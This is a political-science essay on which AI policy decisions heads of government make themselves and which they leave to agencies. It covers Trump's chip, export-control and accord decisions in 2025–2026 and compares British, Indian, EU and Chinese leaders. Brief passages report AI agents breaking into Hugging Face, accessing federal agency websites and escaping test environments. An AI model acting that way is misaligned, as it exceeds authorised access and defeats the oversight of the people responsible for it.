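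Specialists had more say in bringing the models back. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where CAISI and the NSA rejected its first fixes as inadequate. In late June, Lutnick allowed a list of organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The agency heads gradually approved the changes, and both models returned on July 1. None of these accounts describes Trump judging whether a fix was good enough.

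Administration officials and Anthropic still disagree about who was at fault. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials complained that Anthropic had dismissed their concerns and ignored the June order. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. In Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks described the controls as a reluctant step after Amodei refused to act. This is notable because he had opposed the June order, though he had also quarreled with Anthropic for months.

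The June order Trump approved made its process voluntary and ruled out compulsory licensing, but within a month this episode had given his officials something close to compulsory licensing. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the order's process. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) reported that OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen the users of its next model.

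### The accord, the new name and the task force

By September the public had more reason to pay attention. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, had broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In late September OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also accessed the websites of three federal agencies. On September 29 Trump hosted 31 guests at the White House, including most of the industry's leading executives, and announced a voluntary accord under which the companies would largely police themselves.

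Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, describes the accord as a single page with no penalties or timeline. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk signed it, while Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. Details followed in Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), which reports that the signatories agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

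Trump plainly approved the accord, but it is unclear who thought of it or wrote it. Self-regulation suited Sacks and Huang and gave Wiles and Bessent some oversight, so any of the four could have proposed it.

The same day, Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage, which the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). He appears to have initiated this change himself. He had been using the new term in public for at least a week, and told reporters he wanted the change "because it's not artificial". No agency, company or faction is known to have asked for it. It is probably the most personal of all these decisions, but it may also be the least important, since the order did not change the legal definition of AI, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

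On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Michael, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and Wiles.

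Three days before the announcement, Trump told Axios that he would soon name an AI czar, which suggests that he took some part in choosing Clayton. Stan points out that the Force has no legal powers or budget of its own. Its leaders all come from agencies rather than the White House staff, but they now report to the White House on this subject. Curi reports that they have 120 days to make recommendations, and that Kupor thinks these may include dividing AI regulation among several agencies. The Force could therefore end up returning work to agencies, even though it looks like a move to centralize policy.

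Kupor also said that the group follows explicit instructions from Trump that nothing may hold up innovation and that America must stay ahead while finding a safe path. These instructions are broad enough that officials can apply them to many questions without asking Trump again, much as Reagan's officials worked from notebooks of his campaign statements. But people with views as different as Bessent's and Sacks's could each claim to be following them.

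### The talks with Xi

Trump told Axios in June that he had discussed AI with Xi and that the United States was "beating China by a lot". Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that after a summit in September, the American side announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

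A president can't send an aide to a summit in his place, so Trump was certainly involved, and at the least he chose what to raise and what to accept. It is not known whether guardrails were his idea. The reported argument over Blackwell chips in 2025 shows that advisers can keep a subject out of the talks before they begin. The evidence on the November talks is poor because each government describes a private conversation in the way that suits it. Officials will have to decide what counts as a guardrail.

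### What stayed in the agencies

As far as has been reported, much of the technical work did not involve Trump. The Commerce Department's testing office, which was set up under Biden, continued under Trump with a new name and less talk of safety. According to Curi, the department has managed reviews of leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before their release. The June order moved the decision about which models to cover to the NSA, which is also a specialist agency. Wiles's part in the designation is the main exception.

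Specialists also still handle most technical standards. The June order kept the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that includes CAISI, in a consulting role on the classified tests.

Responsibility for procurement is more mixed. In July 2025 Trump signed an order against "woke AI", directing that the models the government buys be truthful and ideologically neutral. The Office of Management and Budget then wrote the guidance, and each agency negotiates its own contracts. There is no sign that Trump worked on the guidance, but he overrode every agency's purchasing decisions on Anthropic in a single post.

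The FTC is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that escaped their test environments. Stan reports that Ferguson opened the inquiry, and nothing suggests that Trump ordered it. But the inquiry is now less separate from the White House than when it began, because Ferguson helps lead a task force that answers to Trump, and he was present when both companies signed the accord.

### A move to the staff, or to the president?

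When the agencies that would normally make decisions on AI didn't make them, the White House staff didn't always take over. In the Anthropic case Bessent mattered as much as anyone, although he runs a department with no formal role in export controls. Sacks, Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang mattered too. Of these four, only Sacks was on the White House staff during any of the interventions described here, and only in 2025. The common view that either agencies or the leader decide doesn't obviously account for the influence of a president's friends and callers.

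It was easier for a small group to make these decisions because most were issued as executive orders, letters, voluntary agreements or social media posts, which a few people can produce in days, rather than as regulations. Kessler told Congress that the letter to Anthropic didn't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, as a normal license decision would. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies.

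No faction won every time. Sacks and his allies stopped the order in May, Wiles and Bessent revived most of it in June, and the security officials got their export controls ten days later. One explanation is that Trump sides with whoever spoke to him last. Another is that events changed the balance between the factions, since the discovery of a jailbreak made it harder to argue that models needed no oversight. The record fits both explanations. If the first is right, the result depends on access to Trump, but if the second is, a different president with the same advisers might have made much the same decisions.

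### How well do salience and complexity predict the record?

The account based on salience and complexity predicted that a president would choose among options on chip exports, stay out of testing standards, and take up the release of new models only after something had gone wrong. Most of the actual decisions were already public when these predictions were made, so a match between them only weakly supports the account.

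Chip exports fit the expectation that heads of government decide salient issues themselves, since Trump was deeply involved. If anything, he was more involved than expected, because he personally bargained over the government's share of revenue from chip sales. Testing standards also fit the expectation that leaders leave technical issues to specialists, since specialists still run the tests.

The release of new models partly fits the prediction. Trump became more involved after an alarm, but the alarm came from Amazon and the security agencies, and no harm had yet reached the public. His role in the export controls also seems smaller than predicted, since cabinet secretaries and staff did most of the work. When the dangers became more visible in September, Trump took a more public role, though not obviously a more detailed one.

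Salience among voters explains the order on state laws poorly. AI was a low priority for most voters, and those who had a view mostly wanted more regulation. The order makes more sense as a response to companies that disliked having to follow many different state laws. Voter salience also explains Biden's order poorly, since hardly any voters named AI as a top concern in 2023. Neither salience nor complexity can explain the new name, which nobody was asking for, and the simplest explanation is Trump's own interest.

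Technical complexity predicts which decisions presidents delegated better than it predicts whether they got involved. Trump decided whether to sell chips to a rival and whether to make testing compulsory, while others set the hacking threshold and judged Anthropic's fixes. Truman, Reagan and Bush divided decisions in much the same way. The revenue share is a partial exception because it was a specific number, though understanding a percentage of sales requires no engineering knowledge.

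These decisions all made the news, often because a president was involved. The list leaves out choices about AI that agencies made quietly, so it overstates how often presidents take part. The table gives the most likely reading of each decision.

| Decision | Main proposers | What reached the president | President's level | Left to others | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order, October 2023 | White House staff under Reed | Probably one text, after many meetings | Approved, may have initiated | Reporting rules and standards (Commerce and others) | Fair, mostly aides' accounts |
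| Repeal and replacement, January 2025 | Campaign and advisers | Apparently one text for each | Approved | Action plan (Sacks, Kratsios, national security adviser) | Good on the promise, weak on the drafting |
| H20 sales, July–August 2025 | Huang | Block the sales or allow them | Chose, says he set the revenue share | Licenses (Commerce) | Fair, Trump's account and Nvidia's filing |
| H200 sales, December 2025 | Huang | Conflicting advice on which chips to sell | Chose | Licensing conditions (Commerce) | Fair |
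| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Sacks | Apparently one text | Approved | Lawsuits (Justice), list of laws (Commerce) | Fair |
| Action against Anthropic, February 2026 | Hegseth and the Pentagon | Unclear | Approved at least the government-wide ban | Formal designation (Pentagon) | Good on the announcements, weak on who began it |
| Order on access to new models, June 2026 | Wiles, Bessent, Cairncross | One draft, with opposing advice on signing it | Refused, then approved a revised version | Tests and thresholds (NSA, Treasury and others) | Good |
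| Export controls on Anthropic, June 2026 | Bessent, Lutnick, Cairncross, the NSA | Unclear | Probably approved | Judging the fixes (CAISI, NSA) | Detailed on officials, thin on Trump |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Approved at least | Audits and standards (companies, task force) | Weak |
| "Super Intelligence" name, September 2026 | Trump | No known alternatives | Initiated | Changing the wording (agencies) | Fairly good |
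| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Approved, probably chose Clayton | Recommendations (the Force) | Fair |
| Talks with Xi, autumn 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | At least chose what to raise | Details of any guardrails (officials) | Weak |
| Model testing and the FTC inquiry | Commerce, Ferguson | Nothing, as far as is known | Uninvolved | Nearly everything | Weak, since it rests on a lack of reports |

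## Do prime ministers, European leaders and China's leader follow the same pattern?

Most heads of government work under different rules from an American president. A British prime minister usually has a majority in Parliament, the leaders of the European Union's 27 member states have to agree with one another, and Xi Jinping leads a party that controls the legislature and the courts. If leaders in all these systems take up salient issues and leave technical ones to officials, the reason is probably their limited time rather than the American constitution.

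### How decisions reach a British prime minister

In Britain the law gives most powers to ministers. In their book on the office of prime minister, Blick and Jones found that 662 pieces of primary legislation mention the health secretary and only 92 mention the prime minister. For secondary legislation, mostly detailed rules made by ministers, the figures are 7,205 and 422. A prime minister has little formal authority over health policy but can dismiss the health secretary.

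Dowding, a political scientist, argues that prime ministers are more powerful than American presidents because they set the agenda, whereas a president mostly has to persuade Congress or veto what it passes. Obama, for example, had to accept a health care law without the public insurance option he preferred. Dowding also thinks a prime minister's staff work on controlling ministers, while a president's staff work on lobbying Congress. The EPA's former managers would probably disagree with this description of the president's staff, because they dealt with many White House offices.

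If Dowding is right about agenda-setting, a prime minister is freer than a president to choose which issues to take up. But ministers can limit that choice. In *Becoming Prime Minister*, Haddon (2019) gives the example of Iain Duncan Smith, who became so closely associated with a reform of welfare payments that David Cameron could hardly change it without risking Duncan Smith's resignation.

Many decisions reach the prime minister in the red box, a case of papers that officials send up every evening and weekend. Margaret Thatcher received up to three boxes an evening and four at weekends. The private secretaries and the chief of staff decide what goes in, and ministers lobby to get their issues included. Haddon adds that the prime minister is the main arbiter when departments can't settle a dispute. Hennessey gave much the same reason why decisions go to the White House.

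A leader who insists on reading everything can slow down the government. Early in Theresa May's time in office, her two chiefs of staff each reviewed every issue before it reached her, and she then reviewed it again in detail. Other parts of the government grew frustrated with the wait. Even so, junior ministers rarely dealt with the prime minister directly. Nick Hurd, who served in several departments from 2017 to 2019, says in the Institute for Government's *Working with Number 10* (2023) that he could probably count on one hand the times he had done so on his own issues.

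British prime ministers have centralized too. Blick and Jones report that the full cabinet met an average of 87 times a year in the 1950s, but only about 40 times a year more recently. By 2005–06, more than a third of the 782 staff in the Cabinet Office, which is supposed to serve the whole cabinet, supported the prime minister. They doubt that centralizing has made prime ministers any better at getting the results they want.

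How much a prime minister takes on also depends on the person. Kaarbo and Hermann (1998), in *Leadership-Styles of Prime Ministers*, asked whether research on presidents' styles also applies to prime ministers, and tried out a way of measuring style on four of them, too few to show how common each style is. Dyson later studied Tony Blair's decisions on Iraq and found, according to Kaarbo (2018) in *Personality and International Politics*, that Blair had a high need for power, believed strongly in his ability to control events, and preferred to make policy within a small group. Haddon quotes Blair's view that sending civil servants' papers to the cabinet for debate was too slow for a fast-changing world. A prime minister like Blair will probably take up more issues than one who is content to let the cabinet settle them.

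### Britain's AI policy under three prime ministers

Rishi Sunak treated frontier AI as a personal project. In May 2023 he met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street, and in June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. His government had already set up a taskforce of researchers, whose chair reported to him and the technology secretary. In October he announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, and the taskforce became its core.

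At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries agreed to a declaration. GZERO Media (2023) credits Sunak with getting China to take part but calls the declaration an unenforceable statement of intent. It also quotes an American policy expert who said that Sunak, with "dire" poll numbers and an election due by January 2025, needed the summit to project success at home. If so, Sunak took up AI in the hope of winning voters rather than in response to their interest in it.

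Sunak did much less on binding rules. In a March 2023 paper, his government left existing regulators to apply general principles to AI, and he said before the summit that Britain would not rush to regulate.

Keir Starmer, who succeeded Rishi Sunak as prime minister in July 2024, was mainly interested in AI as a source of economic growth. In January 2025 he launched an action plan by Matt Clifford, an investor who had helped organize Sunak's summit. The AI Safety Institute stayed in the science and technology department, and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Starmer's party had promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, but the department never produced a bill. By the time Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer, responsibility for AI policy had largely returned to the department.

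In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, was still asking whether voluntary commitments were enough. She addressed her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, rather than the prime minister. She also complained that Clifford had a conflict of interest because he was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of a public research agency. As in the United States, some of the people a leader consults on AI have close ties to AI companies.

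By then Burnham had replaced Starmer and begun to centralize AI policy. In July he created an AI Taskforce whose chair, the former chief scientific adviser Lord Vallance, reports directly to him. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) also announced that responsibility for the AI Security Institute would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. None of this required Burnham to make decisions about AI himself. Narayan, rather than Burnham, leads the Taskforce and gave a speech on AI and security that October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026).

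Burnham became more active at the end of November. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he spoke on a Saturday to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and pressed them on what their own research showed. On the Monday he told a parliamentary committee that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. Self's *Burnham* (2026) reports that he called this a "dangerous tipping point". He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Haddon notes that prime ministers send a strong signal about their priorities by choosing which committees to chair.

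A warning from specialists and a cyberattack seem to have prompted this. The directors of the AI Security Institute had warned Burnham of growing risks in a letter that he asked them to publish, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Hackers had also recently attacked the department that pays welfare benefits, and Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested they had used AI tools. Burnham's own office provided the account of his calls and has an interest in showing him in charge, so some of the initiatives may have been his staff's ideas.

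He still left the technical work to others. His four "guardrails" are general principles. For example, developers should report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage risks. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

### India's summit and its ministry

In India, formal rules assign each subject to a ministry, although the Prime Minister's Office can step in. Narendra Modi co-chaired the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, offered to host the next one, and welcomed other leaders to it in New Delhi in February 2026. Officials organized the event, but the offer to host needed his approval.

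The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology has handled India's AI rules. In March 2024, shortly after Google's Gemini chatbot gave an unflattering answer about Modi, the ministry told companies to get the government's permission before releasing unreliable or undertested models. Start-ups and investors objected, and the ministry dropped the demand within two weeks. It also wrote binding rules on labeling AI-generated content, which took effect in the month of the New Delhi summit. There is no public sign that Modi worked on either measure. He had an obvious personal interest in the Gemini case, but a minister's public complaint and the ministry's order could both have come from people anticipating what he wanted.

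### What reaches the European Council?

The heads of state or government of the EU's member states meet as the European Council. They set the Union's general direction, but the treaties do not let them pass laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes most laws, and national ministers and the European Parliament adopt them. The leaders publish conclusions after each formal summit, so researchers have a record of the issues they took up over several decades. Researchers lack such a record for most heads of government.

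Petya Alexandrova, Marcello Carammia and Arco Timmermans sorted almost 40,000 statements from the European Council's conclusions of 1975 through 2010 into 21 policy fields. Their study is a chapter of Alexandrova Petrova's *Agenda Setting in the European Council* (2014). International affairs took up 24% of the leaders' attention, macroeconomics 15% and the running of the EU itself 11%. Eleven fields received less than 3% each, and science and technology was nearly always among the neglected ones.

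This is weak evidence that leaders avoid technical subjects. Macroeconomics is technical too, and social policy, which usually got little attention as well, is not especially hard to follow. The EU also has limited powers over some of the neglected fields, which would keep them off the agenda however simple they were.

The leaders' attention moved in jumps. From one year to the next, a field could vanish from the conclusions or receive about 30 times its previous share. Alexandrova and her coauthors measured this with L-kurtosis, a statistic that is higher when most changes are very small or very large. It is about 0.12 for a bell curve and was 0.33 for the European Council, close to the figure for hearings in the US Congress. Most fields outside the top three disappeared several times, as we would expect if leaders have to drop one subject to deal with another. According to Eunews (2026),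 the leaders' plans for June 2026 included migration, Gaza, Lebanon, the war in Iran and Russian incursions into EU airspace, so any technical subject would have had strong competition.

Alexandrova Petrova also compared the leaders' agenda with the public's priorities, which the studies of the White House did not do. She examined 11 policy areas from 2003 through 2012 and found statistical evidence in only four that changes in either the agenda or the public's priorities tended to come before changes in the other. Public concern may therefore influence what European leaders discuss on some subjects, but apparently not on most.

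Crises have a clearer effect. Bressanelli, Koop and colleagues (2025), in *The European Council*, searched the European Council's conclusions from 1999 to 2024 for references to 2,585 proposed or adopted laws. The leaders mentioned 451 of them, or about 17%. They mentioned 37% of the laws that responded to a crisis but only 14% of the rest. Laws that redistributed money were also more likely to be mentioned.

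When the leaders gave instructions about a law, they mostly pushed for speed. In 53% of cases they called on ministers and the Parliament to decide, and in 13% they asked for a proposal. On the EU's main climate law, which makes companies pay for their carbon emissions, they asked the Commission for a review, urged a rapid agreement and later told member states to implement the result. The leaders' conclusions have no legal force, though they commit governments politically. Officials draft them before the leaders meet, so a law's mention in them may show only that the leaders approved a text.

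The European Council has arguably become more involved in routine government. A study summarized in the Comparative Agendas Project's *European Union* found that between 1975 and 2011 the leaders moved from picking out a few issues toward regularly monitoring many. The Loop's *What The Economist magazine's coverage reveals about the European Council* doubts that summits suit such work and argues that they handle emergencies better.

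The European leaders' role in AI policy fits this record. In 2017 they asked the Commission for a European approach to AI, and in 2020 for a clear definition of high-risk AI systems. Commission officials then wrote the proposal for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and published the proposal in 2021.

### Macron and the AI Act

A French president has more power than most European leaders, but on EU law he needs the support of other governments. In November 2023, when negotiations on the AI Act were nearly over, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in a joint paper. They wanted companies to follow codes of conduct instead, which would have suited the French start-up Mistral. The three countries' economy ministers had been discussing AI, so the paper does not show how much of this position was due to Emmanuel Macron.

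Macron's own view became clear in December, days after negotiators had agreed on binding rules. He complained publicly that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced. France nevertheless backed the final law in 2024.

Macron cared about an easily stated question, whether the law should regulate the models themselves or only what people use them for. Others worked out which models would face the strictest duties, and settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations in training, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order. Like Truman, Reagan and Bush, Macron took up the political question and left the specification to others, but unlike them he did not get his way.

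Macron had more control over the Paris summit. He decided to host it, co-chaired it with Modi, and used it to promote investment. He announced €109 billion for AI in France, mostly from private investors. Safety, the main subject at Bletchley, received much less attention. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration, but because it was not binding, their refusal did him little harm.

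Officials enforce the AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand information from companies that make general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and fine the companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office does the technical work. Independent experts wrote the code of practice that companies can use to show they are complying.

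The EU's treaties forbid commissioners from taking instructions from any government. Macron can call the Commission's president or press for a change in the law, but he can't order an investigation or stop one.

### How China's leader steers many issues at once

The general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party has no comparable limits, but he has the same shortage of time. The party has developed ways for a leader to influence many issues without spending long on each.

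China's leading small groups are committees that bring together the heads of several ministries and party departments, usually under one of the country's top leaders. Ministries have equal rank and cannot give each other orders, so their disputes go to someone more senior, as Hennessey said of cabinet secretaries in Washington. A permanent office prepares each group's papers and does its daily work. Xi has led an unusually large number of these groups himself, and in 2018 the party turned several of the most important into more permanent commissions.

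Leaders also write short comments, called *pishi*, on documents. *A Unique Pattern of Policymaking in China's Authoritarian Regime* (Wen-Hsuan Tsai, 2015) describes how journalists and researchers write confidential reports for leaders, whose comments can start a new policy. A leader may circle his own name to show that he has read a report, write that he agrees, or tell a ministry to deal with the problem. On the four-step scale, the last two correspond roughly to approving and initiating. The circle is harder to place, since officials may take it as approval.

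A *pishi* lets the leader give an order quickly but does not make the issue easier to understand, so *k*, the difficulty of learning in the Aghion–Tirole model, would stay the same. Whoever writes the reports and chooses which ones to send up may therefore have much of the real authority. Officials lower down must interpret a comment of perhaps one sentence, and may go further than the leader intended because doing too little seems more dangerous than doing too much.

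Xi's public role on AI has mostly been to set the general direction. In April 2025 he led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's 24 most senior officials. A professor gave a lecture, and Xi then called for self-reliance in chips and software, and for faster work on laws and systems to warn of risks. He had led a similar session in 2018. State media publish these remarks, and officials across the country use them as guidance. Xi has also handled AI in diplomacy, most recently in his talks with Trump in November 2026.

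The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has issued the binding rules with other agencies. Four agencies issued rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, and seven issued rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. The rules cover matters such as when a company must register an algorithm and how it should label training data.

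China's rules on generative AI show how little a leader may need to do to influence policy. The first draft, in April 2023, required companies to guarantee that their training data was truthful and accurate. Companies and academics objected, and the final version required companies only to take effective steps to improve the data. It also exempted models that a company does not offer to the public. Between the two versions, a Politburo meeting under Xi called for attention to the development of general AI as well as to its risks. That call could have encouraged officials to soften the draft, but they might well have done so in response to the objections alone.

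The Cyberspace Administration is hard to classify as either an agency or part of the leader's staff. It regulates companies, but it is also the office of a party commission on cyberspace, which Xi led when it began as a leading small group in 2014. Because the same officials can do both jobs, a decision's move from an agency to the leader's staff may be less visible in Beijing than in Washington.

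### Summits for leaders, rules for officials?

The table compares what each leader did on AI with who wrote the binding rules.

| Leader | Leader's main part | Likely level | Who wrote the binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunak | Bletchley summit, AI Safety Institute | Initiated | No law on frontier models |
| Starmer | Plan for economic growth | Approved | No law on frontier models |
| Burnham | Cabinet committee, proposed G20 agreement | At least approved, may have initiated | No law on frontier models so far |
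| Modi | New Delhi summit | Approved, may have initiated | Electronics ministry |
| Macron | Paris summit | Initiated | Does not apply |
| Macron | Opposition to binding rules on models | Took a side, may have initiated | Commission officials, then ministers and the European Parliament |
| Xi | General direction, talks with Trump | At least chose what to stress | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies |

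The pattern is fairly consistent. The leaders' decisions to host AI summits are better evidence of it than their attendance, which is expected at a leaders' summit. By hosting, Sunak, Macron and Modi could each appear as a statesman and attract investors, and a non-binding declaration creates few losers. Weaver's argument about blame helps explain why leaders find hosting summits more appealing than writing rules, since a binding rule gives particular companies a reason to complain.

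Complexity may not be the only reason officials wrote the rules. In the EU and India the law gives them that job, and they would probably have done it even if the subject had been simple. Leaders also sometimes intervene in binding rules, as Macron did when a single question in a long technical law affected a French company and could be put in plain words.

Personal rule seems to make the most difference once a leader has decided to act. Other governments could outvote Macron, a constraint Xi does not face in Beijing. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Xi had made the decision himself after the company's founder, Jack Ma, criticized regulators in a speech. Financial regulation is as technical as most AI policy, yet a single order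 from Xi was apparently enough to stop the listing. This is consistent with Jones and Olken's finding that the death of an autocrat affects economic growth more than the death of a democratic leader.

It is less clear that personal rule makes a leader step in more often. Xi has led many more committees than his predecessors did, but his time is just as limited, and judging by the published record, officials seem to have worked out the details of China's AI rules. That record may miss his involvement, because leaders' written instructions (*pishi*) are usually secret. A lack of press reports that Xi took part in a decision is therefore much weaker evidence that he stayed out of it than it would be for Trump, whose officials leak so much.

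## Does a leader's hand in AI policy give the leader's psychology more weight?

If heads of government make more of the decisions on frontier AI themselves, their temperament, beliefs and appetite for risk may shape policy more. For example, a president who enjoys a gamble might let a company release a model that a cautious president would hold back, while an agency might treat the model the same way under both. But as Greenstein's tests imply, a leader can make a decision personally and still choose what anyone else would have chosen.

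### An illustrative calculation

Imagine a scale for policy on new AI models, where 0 means leaving companies alone and 100 means that nobody may release a powerful model without a license. Two people might become president, and one would prefer a policy 40 points stricter than the other. The expected difference in policy between them is

chance that the leader decides × gap between their preferred choices × share of the choice that officials carry out

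If the leader decides 10% of the time and officials carry out 80% of the choice, the difference is 0.1 × 40 × 0.8 = 3.2 points. If the leader instead decides half the time, but officials carry out only 60% because the choices are hastier, the difference rises to 0.5 × 40 × 0.6 = 12 points. The share carried out would have to fall to 16% to cancel this increase.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured any of the three quantities for AI policy. We can guess at the first from the dozen decisions under Trump described earlier. In about five, he did more than approve what others proposed. But all of these were prominent decisions, so his share of everything the government did on AI must be much smaller. The gap between the two candidates' preferred choices is the hardest to measure, because only one candidate takes office.

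The formula also leaves out the people a leader appoints. It assumes that policy is the same under both presidents whenever the president stays out, but the two presidents would choose different agency heads. If those appointees alone would put policy 15 points apart, greater personal involvement raises the total difference from 3.2 + 0.9 × 15 = 16.7 points to 12 + 0.5 × 15 = 19.5, an increase of about 3 points instead of about 9.

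Psychology also does not explain the whole gap in preferences. If the candidates' parties account for 30 of the 40 points, temperament and personal beliefs explain only the other 10, which account for 3 of the 12 points. The inference would still be correct, because psychology would matter almost four times as much as before (3 points instead of 0.8), but it would remain a small part of the explanation.

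### A new president and a new policy

Almost any Republican who won the 2024 election would probably have repealed Biden's order, as Trump did in January 2025, because the party's platform had promised it. The repeal is therefore weak evidence that Trump's personality shaped the policy, even though he and Biden differ greatly in temperament.

Comparing politicians from the same party is more informative. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, ran against Trump for the 2024 nomination. In late 2025, while Trump was preparing his order against state AI laws, DeSantis opposed the idea and proposed AI rules for Florida. Republicans therefore disagreed, and it may have mattered which of them was president. However, a governor has an obvious reason to defend the powers of states, and DeSantis might have seen the matter differently as president.

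In Britain, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham both led Labour governments, so party can't explain why Burnham stressed the dangers of AI much more than Starmer did. Timing might explain it, since AI models were far more capable in November 2026 than when Starmer published his plan, and Starmer might well have responded to the same warning and cyberattack in the same way.

### Similar limits on chips

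Limits on China's access to chips have lasted through three presidential terms. Trump's first administration cut off the Chinese company Huawei from many chips made with American technology. Biden's Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. In 2025 the second Trump administration dropped a Biden rule that would have limited sales to much of the rest of the world, but kept the main restrictions on China.

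If two such different presidents kept broadly the same policy, their personalities can't have had much effect on its general direction. Rivalry with China is the most likely reason for the continuity, and Congress and security officials would probably have resisted a complete reversal.

The policy became less stable once Trump dealt with it personally. He allowed sales of the H20 and later the H200, although he followed his cabinet's advice on the more advanced Blackwell chips. This is some of the best evidence that a leader's involvement can change AI policy. It is weaker evidence about his psychology, because Jensen Huang was lobbying him hard and China had threatened American industry by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many manufacturers need. Another president would have faced at least the pressure from China. Trump may also have stepped in because he already wanted a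 deal, so the case may not be typical.

### One president who changed course

Comparing Trump's AI policy in 2025 with his AI policy in 2026 holds the leader constant. His temperament presumably didn't change much in a few months, so it can't by itself explain why his policy changed.

*The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes the Trump administration's original approach to AI, which David Sacks helped design. The government would move fast, remove regulatory barriers, and treat China rather than catastrophic accidents as the main threat. After Anthropic introduced Mythos, the White House began considering whether to review models before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) presents the June order as a sharp break with earlier policy.

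Trump's public statements changed much less. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that by September, senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails. That month Huang interrupted a live interview at a conference to take a call from Trump, who told the audience that fears of an AI catastrophe were a "hoax". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reports that Trump also called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". Within days he announced an accord under which companies would accept outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards.

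Trump's beliefs may still explain the form of the new policy. Nearly all of it was voluntary, apart from the export controls on Anthropic. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that he called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". A president who took the danger more seriously might have asked Congress for a licensing law after the same events.

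But some of Trump's officials had their own reasons for preferring self-regulation. Scott Kupor, who helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, worries that fixed rules would soon be out of date. Curi reports that Kupor and others think outside audits and reports made directly to company boards could put as much pressure on companies as traditional oversight, because of their consequences under securities law. If advisers like these would have recommended the same approach to another president, Trump's beliefs matter less.

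### What else could explain these choices?

The table gives a rough judgment of how well each explanation fits the three American cases.

| Explanation | Repeal of Biden's order, 2025 | Lasting limits on chips | Turn toward reviews and audits, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's psychology | Possible | Poor, except perhaps for the H20 and H200 | Poor for the timing, possible for the form |
| Party | Good | Poor | Poor |
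| Advisers and their access | Possible | Good for Blackwell | Good |
| Company executives | Possible | Good for the exceptions | Good for the accord, poor for the export controls |
| Competition with China | Possible | Good | Mixed |
| Incidents | Poor | Poor | Good for the timing |

Company executives have a better claim to authorship of the September accord than Trump or any of his officials. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, the idea came from a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for Xi. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and sent a draft to other executives before their lunch with Trump. Huang gathered support, and two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Semafor and Politico both relied on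 anonymous sources, but their accounts agree on Zuckerberg's role.

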